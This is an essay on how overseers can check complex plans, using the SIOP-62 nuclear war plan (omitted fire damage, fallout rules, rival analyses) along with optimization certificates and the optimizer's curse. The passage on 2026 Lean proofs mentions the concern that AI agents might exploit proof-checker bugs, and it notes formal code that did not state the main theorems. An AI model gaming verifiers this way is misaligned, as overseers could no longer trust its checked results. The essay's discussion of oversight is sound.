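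The test also doesn't establish the right number of weapons for a Soviet target. The planners could reasonably have answered that a Japanese city built largely of wood was a poor guide to a concrete command post. Blackburn's result also deserves some caution. He wrote the paper within a day to win the Army over to the Navy's side, didn't show his working, and admitted that his documentation was far from complete. But the staff had the rules and the records of both bombings, so it could have repeated his calculation and identified any mistakes.

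### Why the planners left out fire

The prediction method is suspect partly because the staff counted only damage from blast. A nuclear explosion also gives off intense heat, which can start fires over a wide area. Sometimes these merge into a mass fire, or firestorm, that burns almost everything inside it. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the staff had neglected damage from heat, fire and fallout. On November 23, 1960, nine days before Gates approved the plan, his military assistant wrote to General Power that counting only blast had perhaps raised the weapons requirement unrealistically. Burr reproduces the letter.

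Omitting fire raises the requirement by lowering the second part of the formula. Suppose blast alone has a 50 percent chance of doing the required damage to a target, and fire raises that chance to 90 percent. With the arrival probability still at 0.55, the planners need eight weapons if they ignore fire and four if they count it.

Lynn Eden, a nuclear historian at Stanford University, argues in *City on Fire* (2004) that this omission allowed the planners to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. By what she considers a very conservative estimate, fire doubles the damage from modern nuclear weapons. In her example, a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon sets 40 to 65 square miles on fire.

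In Burr's summary, her explanation is that the Air Force had learned to see bomb damage as blast damage. The habit began with the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. By the early 1950s Air Force analysts had given targets vulnerability numbers, which let them predict blast damage quite accurately. They knew bombs also caused fires but thought fires depended on too many unknowns. Later tests produced steadily better data about blast. Before a test in Nevada in March 1953, for example, engineers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so they could watch the blast destroy it.

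John Lewis, who planned several such tests for the Defense Department, gives a similar account in *Book Review on Fire* (2005), a letter to *Physics Today*. He recalls that the engineers tested ignition and blast separately so that one effect would not disturb the measurement of the other. Most of the test structures represented theoretical models, not Japanese buildings. As the test results replaced the records from Japan, the fire damage in those records came to seem less important. Lewis calls this "group-think" and denies that there was a conspiracy.

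Eden denies it too. In *Whole World on Fire*, a review of her book, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) read her as alleging one and blamed ordinary bureaucratic inertia instead. Eden (2005) replied, in the same set of letters as Lewis, that she had argued at length against organizational interest as the explanation.

Some evidence suggests that self-interest played a part. Burr quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, as saying in 1980 that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. In 1957 a naval officer at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" one of its own studies and destroyed every copy. The study had found that smaller weapons would do if planners counted all their effects. The officer mentioned fallout, not fire, but habit alone doesn't explain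 destroying a study. Habit explains why so many engineers with nothing to gain left fire out, and self-interest may help explain why nobody in charge hurried to correct them.

A reviewer who looks only for omissions that benefit the planner will miss others, because planners also leave out effects that they sincerely regard as outside their job. The reviewer will find those only by starting from the physical event and listing everything it does.

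### Was fire too uncertain to count?

The planning staff answered its critics in June 1961, in a study of its damage criteria. It wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur" and cited Nagasaki as a city that had burned without one. Eden disputes the example, following the physicist Theodore Postol, who compares the sloping valley at Nagasaki to a fireplace, with walls that contained the fire and a flue that drew it upward.

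Apart from Nagasaki, the staff had a reasonable case. A planner who must guarantee damage has reason not to rely on fire, because rain might prevent it, and one wet week could prevent it at many targets at once. Zimmerman points out that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He also argues that at yields of tens of kilotons, blast does damage farther out than fire, and that only much larger weapons do their damage mainly by fire.

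The records from Hiroshima do not settle that last point. The Cipher Brief reports that, of the buildings damaged or destroyed there, fire completely destroyed 63 percent and blast alone only 5 percent. Zimmerman cites survey maps on which blast destroyed a much larger area than the mass fire did. Both could be right, because one counts buildings and the other measures area, and a building that collapsed and then burned could be attributed to either cause. Harold Brode, a physicist who worked on nuclear weapons effects for decades, writes in another of the *Physics Today* letters (Brode 2005) that the American surveyors complained that the fire made the blast damage hard to assess.

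Even if fire damage was uncertain, the staff could have estimated it instead of counting it as zero. If blast has a 60 percent chance of destroying a target, and fire has an even chance of destroying it when blast does not, the probability of destruction is 80 percent. A planner who enters 60 percent is assuming that fire never helps. The same staff estimated losses to enemy defenses that nobody had located, which were at least as uncertain. An overseer could have asked why the staff estimated one uncertain effect but not the other. Both choices increased the number of weapons.

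### What became of the fire research

Brode spent the first decades of his career improving predictions of blast, then turned to fire in the late 1970s. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues at Pacific-Sierra Research studied fire for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which was responsible for research on weapons effects. In a 1983 report, Brode and Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large fire is bound to develop quickly. They concluded that fire damage could be predicted as reliably as blast damage, despite uncertainties such as the weather. *Measuring the Unthinkable* (Nolan, 2004) describes how the team turned the physics of fire into a model for predicting damage. The model could have given war planners vulnerability numbers that covered both blast and fire.

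The planners kept postponing the change. In his reply to letters about his review, Zimmerman lists some of the delays from Eden's book. The targeting staff asked whether the difference in damage was worth the time and cost, and wanted more work, probably for another year. In 1988 Brode received a letter saying that fire predictions were still a long way off. Zimmerman had defended the planners, but he conceded that they had failed to change for five decades, even when they had good new information.

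According to Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, the method came close to adoption in the early 1990s. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, then cancelled the research. He did not believe anyone could predict fire and saw no need to. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden, meaning that it only made an already devastating attack worse.

That is a sound answer to someone who worries that the attack might fail, because an uncounted effect can only add to the damage. But an overseer who asks whether the plan has too many weapons, or how many people it would kill, needs to know how much damage was left out. In a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, researchers estimated that fire damage reached two to five times as far as blast damage. The error that would explain the Hiroshima test, a factor of two and a half to three in distance, falls within that range. This is suggestive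 at best, since the study probably concerned much larger weapons.

Brode kept working on nuclear fire after the cancellation. He wrote a guide to it in 2000 for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, another Pentagon body, and a note in 2004 about a workshop on the subject, subtitled "You Can't Get There from Here". Both are listed in the Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of their papers.

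It is unclear whether American planners count fire today. Strategic Command's 2020 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, bases the probability of damage on the weapon's power, accuracy and height of burst and on the target's size and hardness. None of these is specific to fire, but planners could correct for fire elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* cites National Academies reports published since 2023, which suggest that little has changed. The Defense Department's assessments have been limited to immediate effects useful in military operations, such as blast and local fallout.

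### Counting the fallout from one weapon

The staff calculated fallout only to check the plan against the Joint Chiefs' limits on radiation in friendly, neutral and satellite countries near the targets. For this check, the staff counted only the largest weapon assigned to each aim point.

That rule is inconsistent with the arrival factors. Four weapons that each have a 0.55 chance of arriving will produce 2.2 explosions on average, and at the confident planner's 0.75 they will produce three. So even a planner who was pessimistic about every weapon should have expected more than one explosion. The staff sent extra weapons because it thought some would get through when others failed, but it calculated fallout as if all the extra ones would fail. The rule therefore left out any fallout from the additional weapons. The true dose would not necessarily have been two or three times higher, because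 those weapons might have been smaller or might have exploded high in the air, which creates much less local fallout.

SIOP-62 was therefore biased toward a larger attack, because ignoring fire made additional weapons look necessary and the fallout rule made them look harmless.

The Strategic Air Command's histories disagree about whether the first plan met the limits even under this rule. The history of SIOP-63 records that it did, because the planners set many weapons to explode in the air instead of at ground level. According to Burr, the history of SIOP-62 acknowledges that the radiation would have exceeded the limits.

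For SIOP-63, the Joint Chiefs told the planning staff to add up the fallout from successive weapons, which showed that doses at some monitoring points would exceed the limits. The planners reduced the power of some weapons, raised the height at which they would explode and changed which aircraft or missiles would carry them, but in May 1962 some doses were still too high. They also looked into cancelling or reducing some attacks, but under some conditions the doses still exceeded the limits. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan in June anyway. They told the planners to keep looking for ways to meet the limits and had their own staff reexamine the criteria behind those limits. The calculation still left out fallout from enemy weapons.

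## Checking that a plan is optimal without repeating the search

The Joint Chiefs' briefers told Kennedy that SIOP-62 was the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces, meaning that no other plan those forces could have carried out would have been better. An overseer can't test that claim by recalculating one aim point, and there are too many possible plans to examine one by one. But for some kinds of problem, the planner can supply a short proof that no better plan exists, and anyone who can multiply and add can check it.

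A plan is optimal if it scores best on a particular objective, within particular limits, according to a particular model of what each action achieves. Changing any of these could make a different plan optimal.

Planners also use the word "optimum" loosely. In Omaha a computer searched for the smallest number of aim points, but the planners then assigned bombers one at a time, accepting any sortie with a good enough chance of reaching its target. They never looked for the best combination of sorties, so nobody could have proved that this part of the plan was optimal.

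### A proof that no plan scores higher

Suppose an aid agency is sending supplies to a flooded town. It has four trucks, and its warehouse holds three truckloads of medicine and plenty of food. The planner gives each load of medicine 3 points and each load of food 2. If x is the number of loads of medicine and y the number of loads of food, the problem is to

maximize 3x + 2y, with x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3,

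where neither x nor y can be negative. The planner proposes x = 3 and y = 1, which scores 11.

To check this, the overseer doubles the first limit and adds the second:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which is the same as 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The left side is now the score. Every plan that respects the two limits must also respect their sum, so no plan can score more than 11. The proposed plan scores exactly 11, so the overseer knows it is optimal without examining any other plan.

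The multipliers 2 and 1 are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone check a result without repeating the search that found it. The example is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the limits only add up quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. Whenever a linear program has a best plan, some set of multipliers proves that it is best, a result called duality. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) explains that the plan and its multipliers are enough for an effective check. For a problem with a million quantities, a planner might need hours to find both, but the overseer's computer only has to do the multiplications and compare the totals.

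Problems are harder when the quantities must be whole numbers, as with trucks and bombs. Suppose each crate takes up two pallets and there is room for three pallets. If x is the number of crates, the limit is 2x ≤ 3. Multipliers alone can prove only that x is at most 1.5, although the best real plan is one crate. The certificate can close this gap by splitting the problem into cases. Either the plan has at most one crate, or it has at least two, which don't fit. Large problems may need a great many cases, so some certificates are very long.

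Software can now write and check certificates of optimality. In 2016, according to *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, most people could do little more than run several programs on the same problem and compare the answers. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an optimization program that can save its solution, with a proof of optimality, to a file that a separate program can check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents build checkers for programs that the user does not trust. One such program, clingo, looks for combinations that satisfy a set of rules. A reader can confirm by inspection that a combination satisfies the rules, but not that it is the best one, so the researchers had clingo write a certificate as it worked.

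A certificate covers the problem only as it was given to the computer. *The Refutation Gap* (2026), which certifies that certain programs are as small as possible, acknowledges this limitation. Its encoding leaves out some candidates to avoid duplicated work, and the certificate doesn't cover the argument that leaving them out is harmless.

### What each limit costs

The multipliers also measure how much each limit holds down the score. If one truck breaks down, the first limit drops from 4 to 3. The best plan is then three loads of medicine and no food, which scores 9, so the score falls by 2 points. If the warehouse loses a load of medicine instead, the best plan is two loads of each, which scores 10, so the score falls by 1 point. These reductions, 2 and 1, are the multipliers in the certificate, and economists call them shadow prices.

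Shadow prices are useful to an overseer who wrote some of the limits. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-63 even though some fallout doses exceeded their limits. If the plan had come from a linear program, the staff could have told them how much each fallout limit would reduce the expected damage to the targets, and the Chiefs could have decided which limits were worth that reduction. Small changes to a limit with a shadow price of zero don't affect the score, so there is little point in arguing over that limit. For any limit in the assumption register, the shadow price is a first estimate of its effect on the plan.

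The estimate holds only for changes up to a certain size. Losing a second truck would lower the score by 3 points instead of 2, because the plan would have no food left to drop and would have to give up medicine. A fourth load of medicine would add 1 point, but a fifth would add nothing, because the trucks would be full. The overseer should therefore ask for the range over which each estimate holds.

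### When the objective is wrong

Suppose the town's clinic already has most of the medicine it needs, so the true benefit of each load of medicine is 1 instead of 3. The certified plan is then worth only 5, while four loads of food are worth 8. The certificate is still valid, because it proves the plan is optimal for 3x + 2y, which still counts each load of medicine as 3.

An overseer can challenge the plan without knowing the true benefit. All four trucks leave full either way, so the only choice is whether to replace a load of food with a load of medicine. The planner's answer is right if medicine is worth more than food by any amount. At 2.1 points per load of medicine the plan stays the same, and at 1.9 the best plan has no medicine. The overseer can therefore ask a doctor in the town which load people need more, which is much easier to answer than whether medicine deserves 3 points.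 In a larger plan, the overseer can have the planner calculate how far each value could move before the plan changed.

### What computer-checked proofs leave to the reader

Mathematicians divided the work of checking in much the same way in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that an internal AI model had generated the proof, that it existed only in Lean, and that mathematicians would need some time to digest it.

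They needed only a day to accept it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why its signatories had full confidence in the result. The code compiled, several checkers accepted the proof, and two comparison tools confirmed that it proved the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. Computers did all of these checks, but people had to judge whether Mathlib's version really was the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Because the statement came from the shared library, nobody had to rely on Alpöge's own wording of what he had proved.

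Proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He built one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof. That checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

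The reader's share of the work is small, but it is easy to skip. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a person overseeing machine-written proofs has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. The blogger found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, in a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did.

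The outside force in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is a subtler case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) announced a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The announcement mentions the force, but the abstract of OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, does not, and the table of contents first mentions it in the title of section 10.

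The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, but most experts had in mind a fluid without one. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the prize problem was settled but the main problem was not. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) showed that the force was essential to OpenAI's construction and could not vanish near the point of breakdown. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved the case without a force, as Tao reported. OpenAI's proof was correct and met the written terms, but the question most experts cared about stayed open for ten weeks. An overseer's written guidance can fail in the same way if the planner satisfies its wording through an option the overseer did not have in mind.

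Conditions can also be so strict that a result establishes almost nothing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five collections of Lean problems, found defects that included "vacuous" theorems, which are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions. Similarly, a plan can be optimal because the limits exclude serious alternatives. The ground rules of September 1960 required the planners to apply all available alert forces, so even a perfect certificate would have proved SIOP-62 optimal only among plans that held none of those forces back.

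### Why the plan with the best estimate disappoints

The planner's numbers are usually estimates, and choosing the plan with the highest estimate introduces a bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate, even if nobody slanted the estimates. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and a plan is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high.

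The effect is easiest to see when all the plans are equally good. Suppose the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look better than it is by 0.85 if there are three plans, about 1.5 if there are 10, about 2.5 if there are 100 and about 3.2 if there are 1,000. In the relief example, if the errors in the estimated number of people helped have a standard deviation of 1,000, the plan with the highest estimate among 100 equally good plans will seem to help about 2,500 more people than it does, on average.

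The bias shrinks when some plans really are better than others. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the planner picks the best option 73 percent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article. The original gave the disappointment as 0.22, but a reader found an error in the simulation.

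A certificate of optimality does not protect the overseer from a plan that performs worse than forecast, because it proves only that the plan has the highest estimate. A more powerful search can make the shortfall larger, since comparing a million options gives the planner more chances to choose an overestimated one than comparing ten does. The chosen plan may still be the best one available, but the overseer should expect less from it than the planner forecasts. An error that affects every plan equally, such as a wrong population figure, is a separate problem.

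Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before ranking the plans. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes the procedure, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates, and describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then pulls each estimate toward the prior average. In the simplest case,

adjusted estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average),

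where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance), and a variance is the square of a standard deviation. Less accurate estimates move further.

Suppose relief operations of this size help 50,000 people on average. The planner estimates that plan A will help 80,000, with a standard error of 10,000, and that plan B will help 75,000, with a standard error of 5,000. The table shows how the ranking depends on how much the number of people helped varies between such operations.

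| Standard deviation of the prior | Plan A, adjusted | Plan B, adjusted | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65,000 | 70,000 | B |
| 20,000 | 74,000 | about 73,500 | A |

The correction therefore depends on the assumed prior, and a planner who wants plan A can get it by choosing a wide one. An overseer should ask where the prior came from. For relief work it could come from records of past operations, but in 1960 there were no records of past nuclear wars to use. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method can estimate the prior from the options themselves, but the overseer can use it only if the planner hands over its estimates for the plans it rejected. Even without calculating the correction, an overseer can ask how many plans the planner compared and how accurate the estimates are.

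### Asking for different plans that score almost as well

If the estimates are uncertain by 10 percent, a plan that scores 3 percent below the optimum may well be just as good. So an overseer can ask for plans that score within a few percent of the optimum but differ from it as much as possible. The overseer doesn't need to understand how the planner found the original plan to ask for this.

Analysts call the method modeling to generate alternatives. The planner first finds the best score, then requires every plan to reach some share of it, such as 90 percent. The planner then replaces the original objective with finding a plan as different as possible from those already found, and runs the search again. The idea comes from public planning. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on power systems, cites a 1979 article on public-sector planning by E. D. Brill and a later article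 that tried the method on land use.

In the relief example, 90 percent of the best score is 9.9. Two loads of medicine and two of food score 10, so the agency can double the food and lose one point. If the true benefit of medicine is 1, this plan is worth 6 and the original 5.

The overseer can also learn what all the near-optimal plans have in common. A plan within 10 percent of the optimum scores at least 9.9, so 3x + 2y ≥ 9.9. Doubling the truck limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Subtracting the second inequality from the first leaves x ≥ 1.9, so every such plan carries at least two full loads of medicine. This short proof is itself a certificate. An overseer who wants to send less medicine has to challenge the points, the limits or the 10 percent threshold.

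Energy planners use the method widely. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) applies it to importing fuels and chemicals made with electricity. For each import route, the study counts every design within 10 percent of the lowest cost as near-optimal and maps the boundary of that set. A computer can then generate many alternatives within seconds by blending designs it already has, without searching again, because any blend of two near-optimal designs in a linear model is also near-optimal.

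*G-ORACLE* (2026) summarizes what other energy researchers have found this way. Some compared near-optimal designs and found a trade-off between low cost and fairness between regions, which they would have missed by looking only at the cheapest plan. Others looked for designs that stayed near-optimal in many weather years. One study found that Switzerland's electricity system had developed very differently from the cheapest path, which is a reason not to treat that path as a forecast or a standard.

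If the near-optimal plans differ widely, the overseer can choose among them on grounds the planner never scored, such as fairness or public support, and lose little on the objective. When they are all similar, the objective and the limits largely dictate the plan, so the overseer should contest those. For the cautious planner's aim point, four weapons gave a 93 percent chance of the required damage and three gave 87 percent. If many of SIOP-62's aim points were similar, the Chiefs could have asked for the plan with the fewest weapons within a few points of the original, and learned how many weapons served only to meet the 90 percent requirement.

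The planner's first few alternatives may not show the full range. *ORACLE* (2025) warns that most versions of the method search by rules of thumb and rarely guarantee that they have covered all of it. It is therefore safer for the overseer to name the changes that matter, such as fewer weapons or less fallout on neighboring countries, and ask how far the plan can go in each direction before its score falls below the limit.

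## Building a rival plan or simulation

When an overseer asks the planner for alternatives, the planner still writes them, but the overseer can instead have someone else build a rival plan or simulation. A rival plan pursues the overseer's aims in a different way, and a rival simulation independently estimates what the existing plan would do. Either one takes far more work than recalculating a line or checking a certificate. Four groups built something like this to challenge American nuclear planning. One was a pair of officials who made a rough calculation, and another was a research team that worked for about two years.

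### The Navy's simulation of SIOP-62

The planning staff in Omaha had already begun to test its own work. On December 5, 1960, three days after the plan's approval, General Power ordered a war game of SIOP-62 to measure the plan's effectiveness, improve later plans and train the planners. In the manual version, opposing teams would make the decisions while a control group enforced the rules. In the other, a computer would run a mathematical model that included chance. Power settled any disagreements about the assumptions, as he did those about the planning factors.

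In early August 1961, with this work well along, the head of the Navy sent Strategic Air Command (SAC) the results of a simulation the Navy had run with help from civilian organizations. SAC's historian recorded the reaction of Power, its commander, but not what the Navy had assumed or found. Power considered the conclusions invalid because the assumptions were unrealistic. He also complained that the civilians had seen sensitive information about American tactics and the strengths and weaknesses of American forces, which might have compromised the war plan. He stopped all his staff's hand-played games, had the information from them destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to have other commands stop gaming SAC's forces.

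The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked. The Chiefs compromised by barring civilian contractors from war games of current plans but letting commanders go on evaluating the parts of a plan that directly concerned them. In November they assigned the gaming of the main war plans to the JSTPS director and the commanders of the forces. The games were supposed to reveal weaknesses and help the Chiefs review the plan, but the people running them would have written the plan or would have to carry it out.

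Power may have been right about the Navy's assumptions, since the Navy had its own reasons to find fault with the plan. But he could have checked by rerunning the simulation with assumptions he considered realistic, and if the conclusions had changed, he would have had a strong reply. If the civilians were a security risk, the Chiefs' ban addressed it. Neither complaint obviously required him to destroy the records of his own staff's games.

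A computer study survived, though it was much more modest than the staff had intended. It examined bombers and missiles lost before launch and found that enemy attack was the most important cause. The staff concluded that future estimates should allow for these losses. SIOP-62 had not, so even the planner's own reduced game revealed a missing factor. The hand-played games might have revealed others.

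### WSEG Report 50

The Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) also employed civilian scientists, but it was better placed than the Navy's contractors because its scientists worked alongside officers inside the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs had requested the study that became Report 50. WSEG finished the report on December 27, 1960. Col. Chapla sent the summary to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser (Chapla, 1961, *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31*).

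The report evaluated the bombers and missiles the United States expected to have between 1964 and 1967. It tested several premises that SIOP-62 shared, though it was neither a rival war plan nor a simulation of SIOP-62.

WSEG got much of its data from the armed services, including their weapon deployment schedules. It estimated each weapon type's annual cost and compared the types by how many targets each could destroy per dollar. It did not accept every figure it received. It expected new weapons to arrive on time but to be less accurate and reliable at first than planned, and it warned that early cost estimates for a new weapon were almost always much too low. It therefore treated a difference between two weapons as meaningful only if it was large and did not depend much on the assumptions.

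The most important finding was that attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, which were among SIOP-62's main targets, might not save most Americans. The evaluators made assumptions that favored the attacker: the United States struck first, knew the location of about 90 percent of the Soviet Union's fixed missile sites and could destroy them. Even so, without shelters or missile defenses, more than 75 percent of Americans would die if the Soviets had deployed either mobile missiles or missiles that could launch on warning. When a critic grants the planner such favorable assumptions and still gets a bad result, it is hard to dismiss the critic for lacking better data.

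WSEG also examined the damage calculations' assumption that someone would be alive to give the order. The President might have 15 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles and none of an attack from submarines. A fairly small number of missiles, possibly too small for the warning system to detect, could destroy the few protected command posts. WSEG concluded that American forces were prepared for a "one-shot" war, with almost no means of learning what the first attack had destroyed.

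The services that had supplied the data did not welcome some of WSEG's recommendations. WSEG advised against buying more of the Air Force's B-58 bombers and against putting Polaris missiles on the Navy's cruisers. This is some evidence that relying on the services' figures had not made it their advocate.

Senior officials paid close attention to Report 50, partly because Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961 and ordered a review of nearly every major defense program. WSEG had recommended holding weapons in reserve and building a command system that could survive an attack. The guidance for SIOP-63 later called for the United States to keep effective, controlled forces throughout a war. It is hard to say how much the report contributed to this guidance, because Kennedy's officials already wanted more choices in a crisis.

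### Kaysen's rough alternative

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening Western access to West Berlin. If fighting there went badly for the Americans, the military's next step was SIOP-62. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had picked bombing targets in Germany during the Second World War, had joined the White House staff that year. He wanted to know whether a smaller attack was possible, and worked on the problem with Harry Rowen, one of McNamara's senior staff. On September 5 he made the case for one to General Maxwell Taylor, the President's military representative, in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961).

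The planners estimated that the alert force would kill 37 percent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 percent. Kaysen asked whether the President would really be ready to order such an attack because Soviet troops had turned back three American divisions in East Germany. He also thought the plan made Soviet retaliation inevitable, most probably against American and European cities.

Kaysen traced the plan's rigidity partly to the planners' belief that the Soviets would attack cities whatever the United States did, so they saw little reason to spare Soviet cities. He objected that they had not seriously considered whether the Soviet choice of targets might depend on the American choice. If it did, the plan could bring about the attack on cities that the planners expected.

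Kaysen then sketched an alternative whose main target list had 88 aim points, compared with 1,077 in SIOP-62. It concentrated on Soviet forces that could reach the United States and kept a large American reserve, partly to give the Soviets a reason to spare cities. He estimated that the first raid might kill fewer than a million people, and probably not much more than 500,000.

Kaysen called his plan "crude and sketchy" and admitted that one of its main allowances for losses was quite arbitrary. The attack might succeed completely, or the Soviets might detect it and launch most of their force. Even a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people. The plan was too rough to justify starting a war, and Kaysen did not propose starting one based on it. He attached a draft request for the planners to work out alternatives properly, with casualty estimates under several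 assumptions and their confidence in each result.

To contest SIOP-62, the sketch only had to show that a much smaller plan was plausible enough to deserve the planners' time, and it did that well. Its 88 aim points and death toll were open to correction, but they were so far from SIOP-62's figures that moderate errors would not have closed the gap.

Kaysen also found problems by reading the existing plan. Its evaluation left out the destruction of American bases, an omission that the staff's own study addressed later that year. It also gave a single set of results instead of a range. One paper counted 2,258 aircraft and missiles in one place and 2,338 in another, without explaining the difference.

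Smith (1961) condensed the memorandum for Taylor in a summary also called *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, recounts that Taylor gave Kennedy this summary on September 19. The same day, Taylor sent the Joint Chiefs a list of questions about whether an attack could avoid cities or leave out China and Eastern Europe, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. Power met Kennedy the next day, but the brief record mentions no discussion of an alternative plan. Power did question the intelligence estimate that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for missiles that could reach the United States, and Kaysen's sketch depended on a similar estimate.

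General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered on October 11. He thought SIOP-62 was "far better than anything previously in existence". That was probably true, but Kaysen had compared it with a smaller plan, not with its predecessors. Lemnitzer also accepted the need for flexibility, but made the more relevant argument that the United States did not yet have enough forces that could survive an attack, and that vulnerable forces have to be used quickly. He expected the next plan to be more flexible. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with only the massive attack.

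Some of Kaysen's White House colleagues objected for the opposite reason. They thought that planning a small first strike was a step toward carrying it out. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen conceded that this objection had some merit. But he thought his colleagues were overlooking another risk, that having a plan only for a huge attack might make a huge attack more likely. He insisted that he and Rowen had wanted to see what a smaller plan would look like, not to use it. He called their work a "back of the envelope" calculation, which McNamara later had his own staff refine. By 1986 he was no longer sure there was a sensible answer to the question of how small a nuclear strike could be.

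When an overseer commissions a rival plan, a sketch made to expose an assumption can be kept as an option, and someone in a hurry may later mistake it for a finished plan. Kaysen's colleagues saw this risk. Whoever writes the sketch should state on the first page what they have not checked.

### A reconstruction from public data

In 1999 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began to model the war plan without the access to secret information that the Navy, WSEG and Kaysen had. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) describes the model, which included a database of almost 7,000 potential targets in Russia. The group combined satellite images, maps, census and weather records, arms control declarations, declassified documents and the American government's own data and software on weapons effects. Private foundations paid for the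 work, a software company donated its mapping program, and a university team adapted the program. The model ran on personal computers.

The researchers simulated two attacks. The first used about 1,300 warheads against Russia's nuclear forces. It destroyed most of those forces but also caused 11 to 17 million civilian casualties, including 8 to 12 million deaths. The second used either 150 or 192 warheads, less than 3 percent of the American arsenal, against cities and caused more than 50 million casualties.

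The first result tested a common defense of targeting military forces, that such attacks would largely spare civilians. In the simulation, many of the weapons exploded at ground level and produced fallout that drifted over populated areas. Casualties varied with the month's wind and with how many people took shelter, but stayed in the millions. According to McKinzie and colleagues, the officials in charge of the war plan had refused the year before, even in closed Senate testimony, to say how many civilians an attack on Russia would kill. The reconstruction gave the public an estimate to discuss.

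The researchers believed that their first scenario closely resembled a real option in the war plan, but they could not compare the two. Their argument that a few hundred warheads would be enough to deter Russia also went beyond their model. A model that estimates deaths from blast and fallout can't determine how many deaths a foreign government would risk.

They recommended abolishing the SIOP in its existing form and having a joint civilian and military staff plan the use of nuclear weapons, with oversight by Congress. The planners had no duty to answer an environmental group. President George W. Bush had called for a smaller arsenal before the reconstruction appeared, so the reconstruction probably had little influence on the further cuts that the United States and Russia agreed on in 2002.

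### Copying or changing the inputs

Anyone building a rival plan or simulation has to decide whether to use the planner's inputs. If the inputs are the same and the results differ, the difference must come from the method. But such a rival, like a faithful rerun, relies on the planner's premises and so can't test them. WSEG's comparisons, for example, could not show whether the services' deployment schedules were realistic.

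A rival plan can test the original plan's premises by using different inputs. Kaysen kept the government's intelligence about Soviet forces but changed the objective, from destroying a mix of military and urban targets to disabling the forces that threatened the United States. That made it fairly clear why his target list was shorter.

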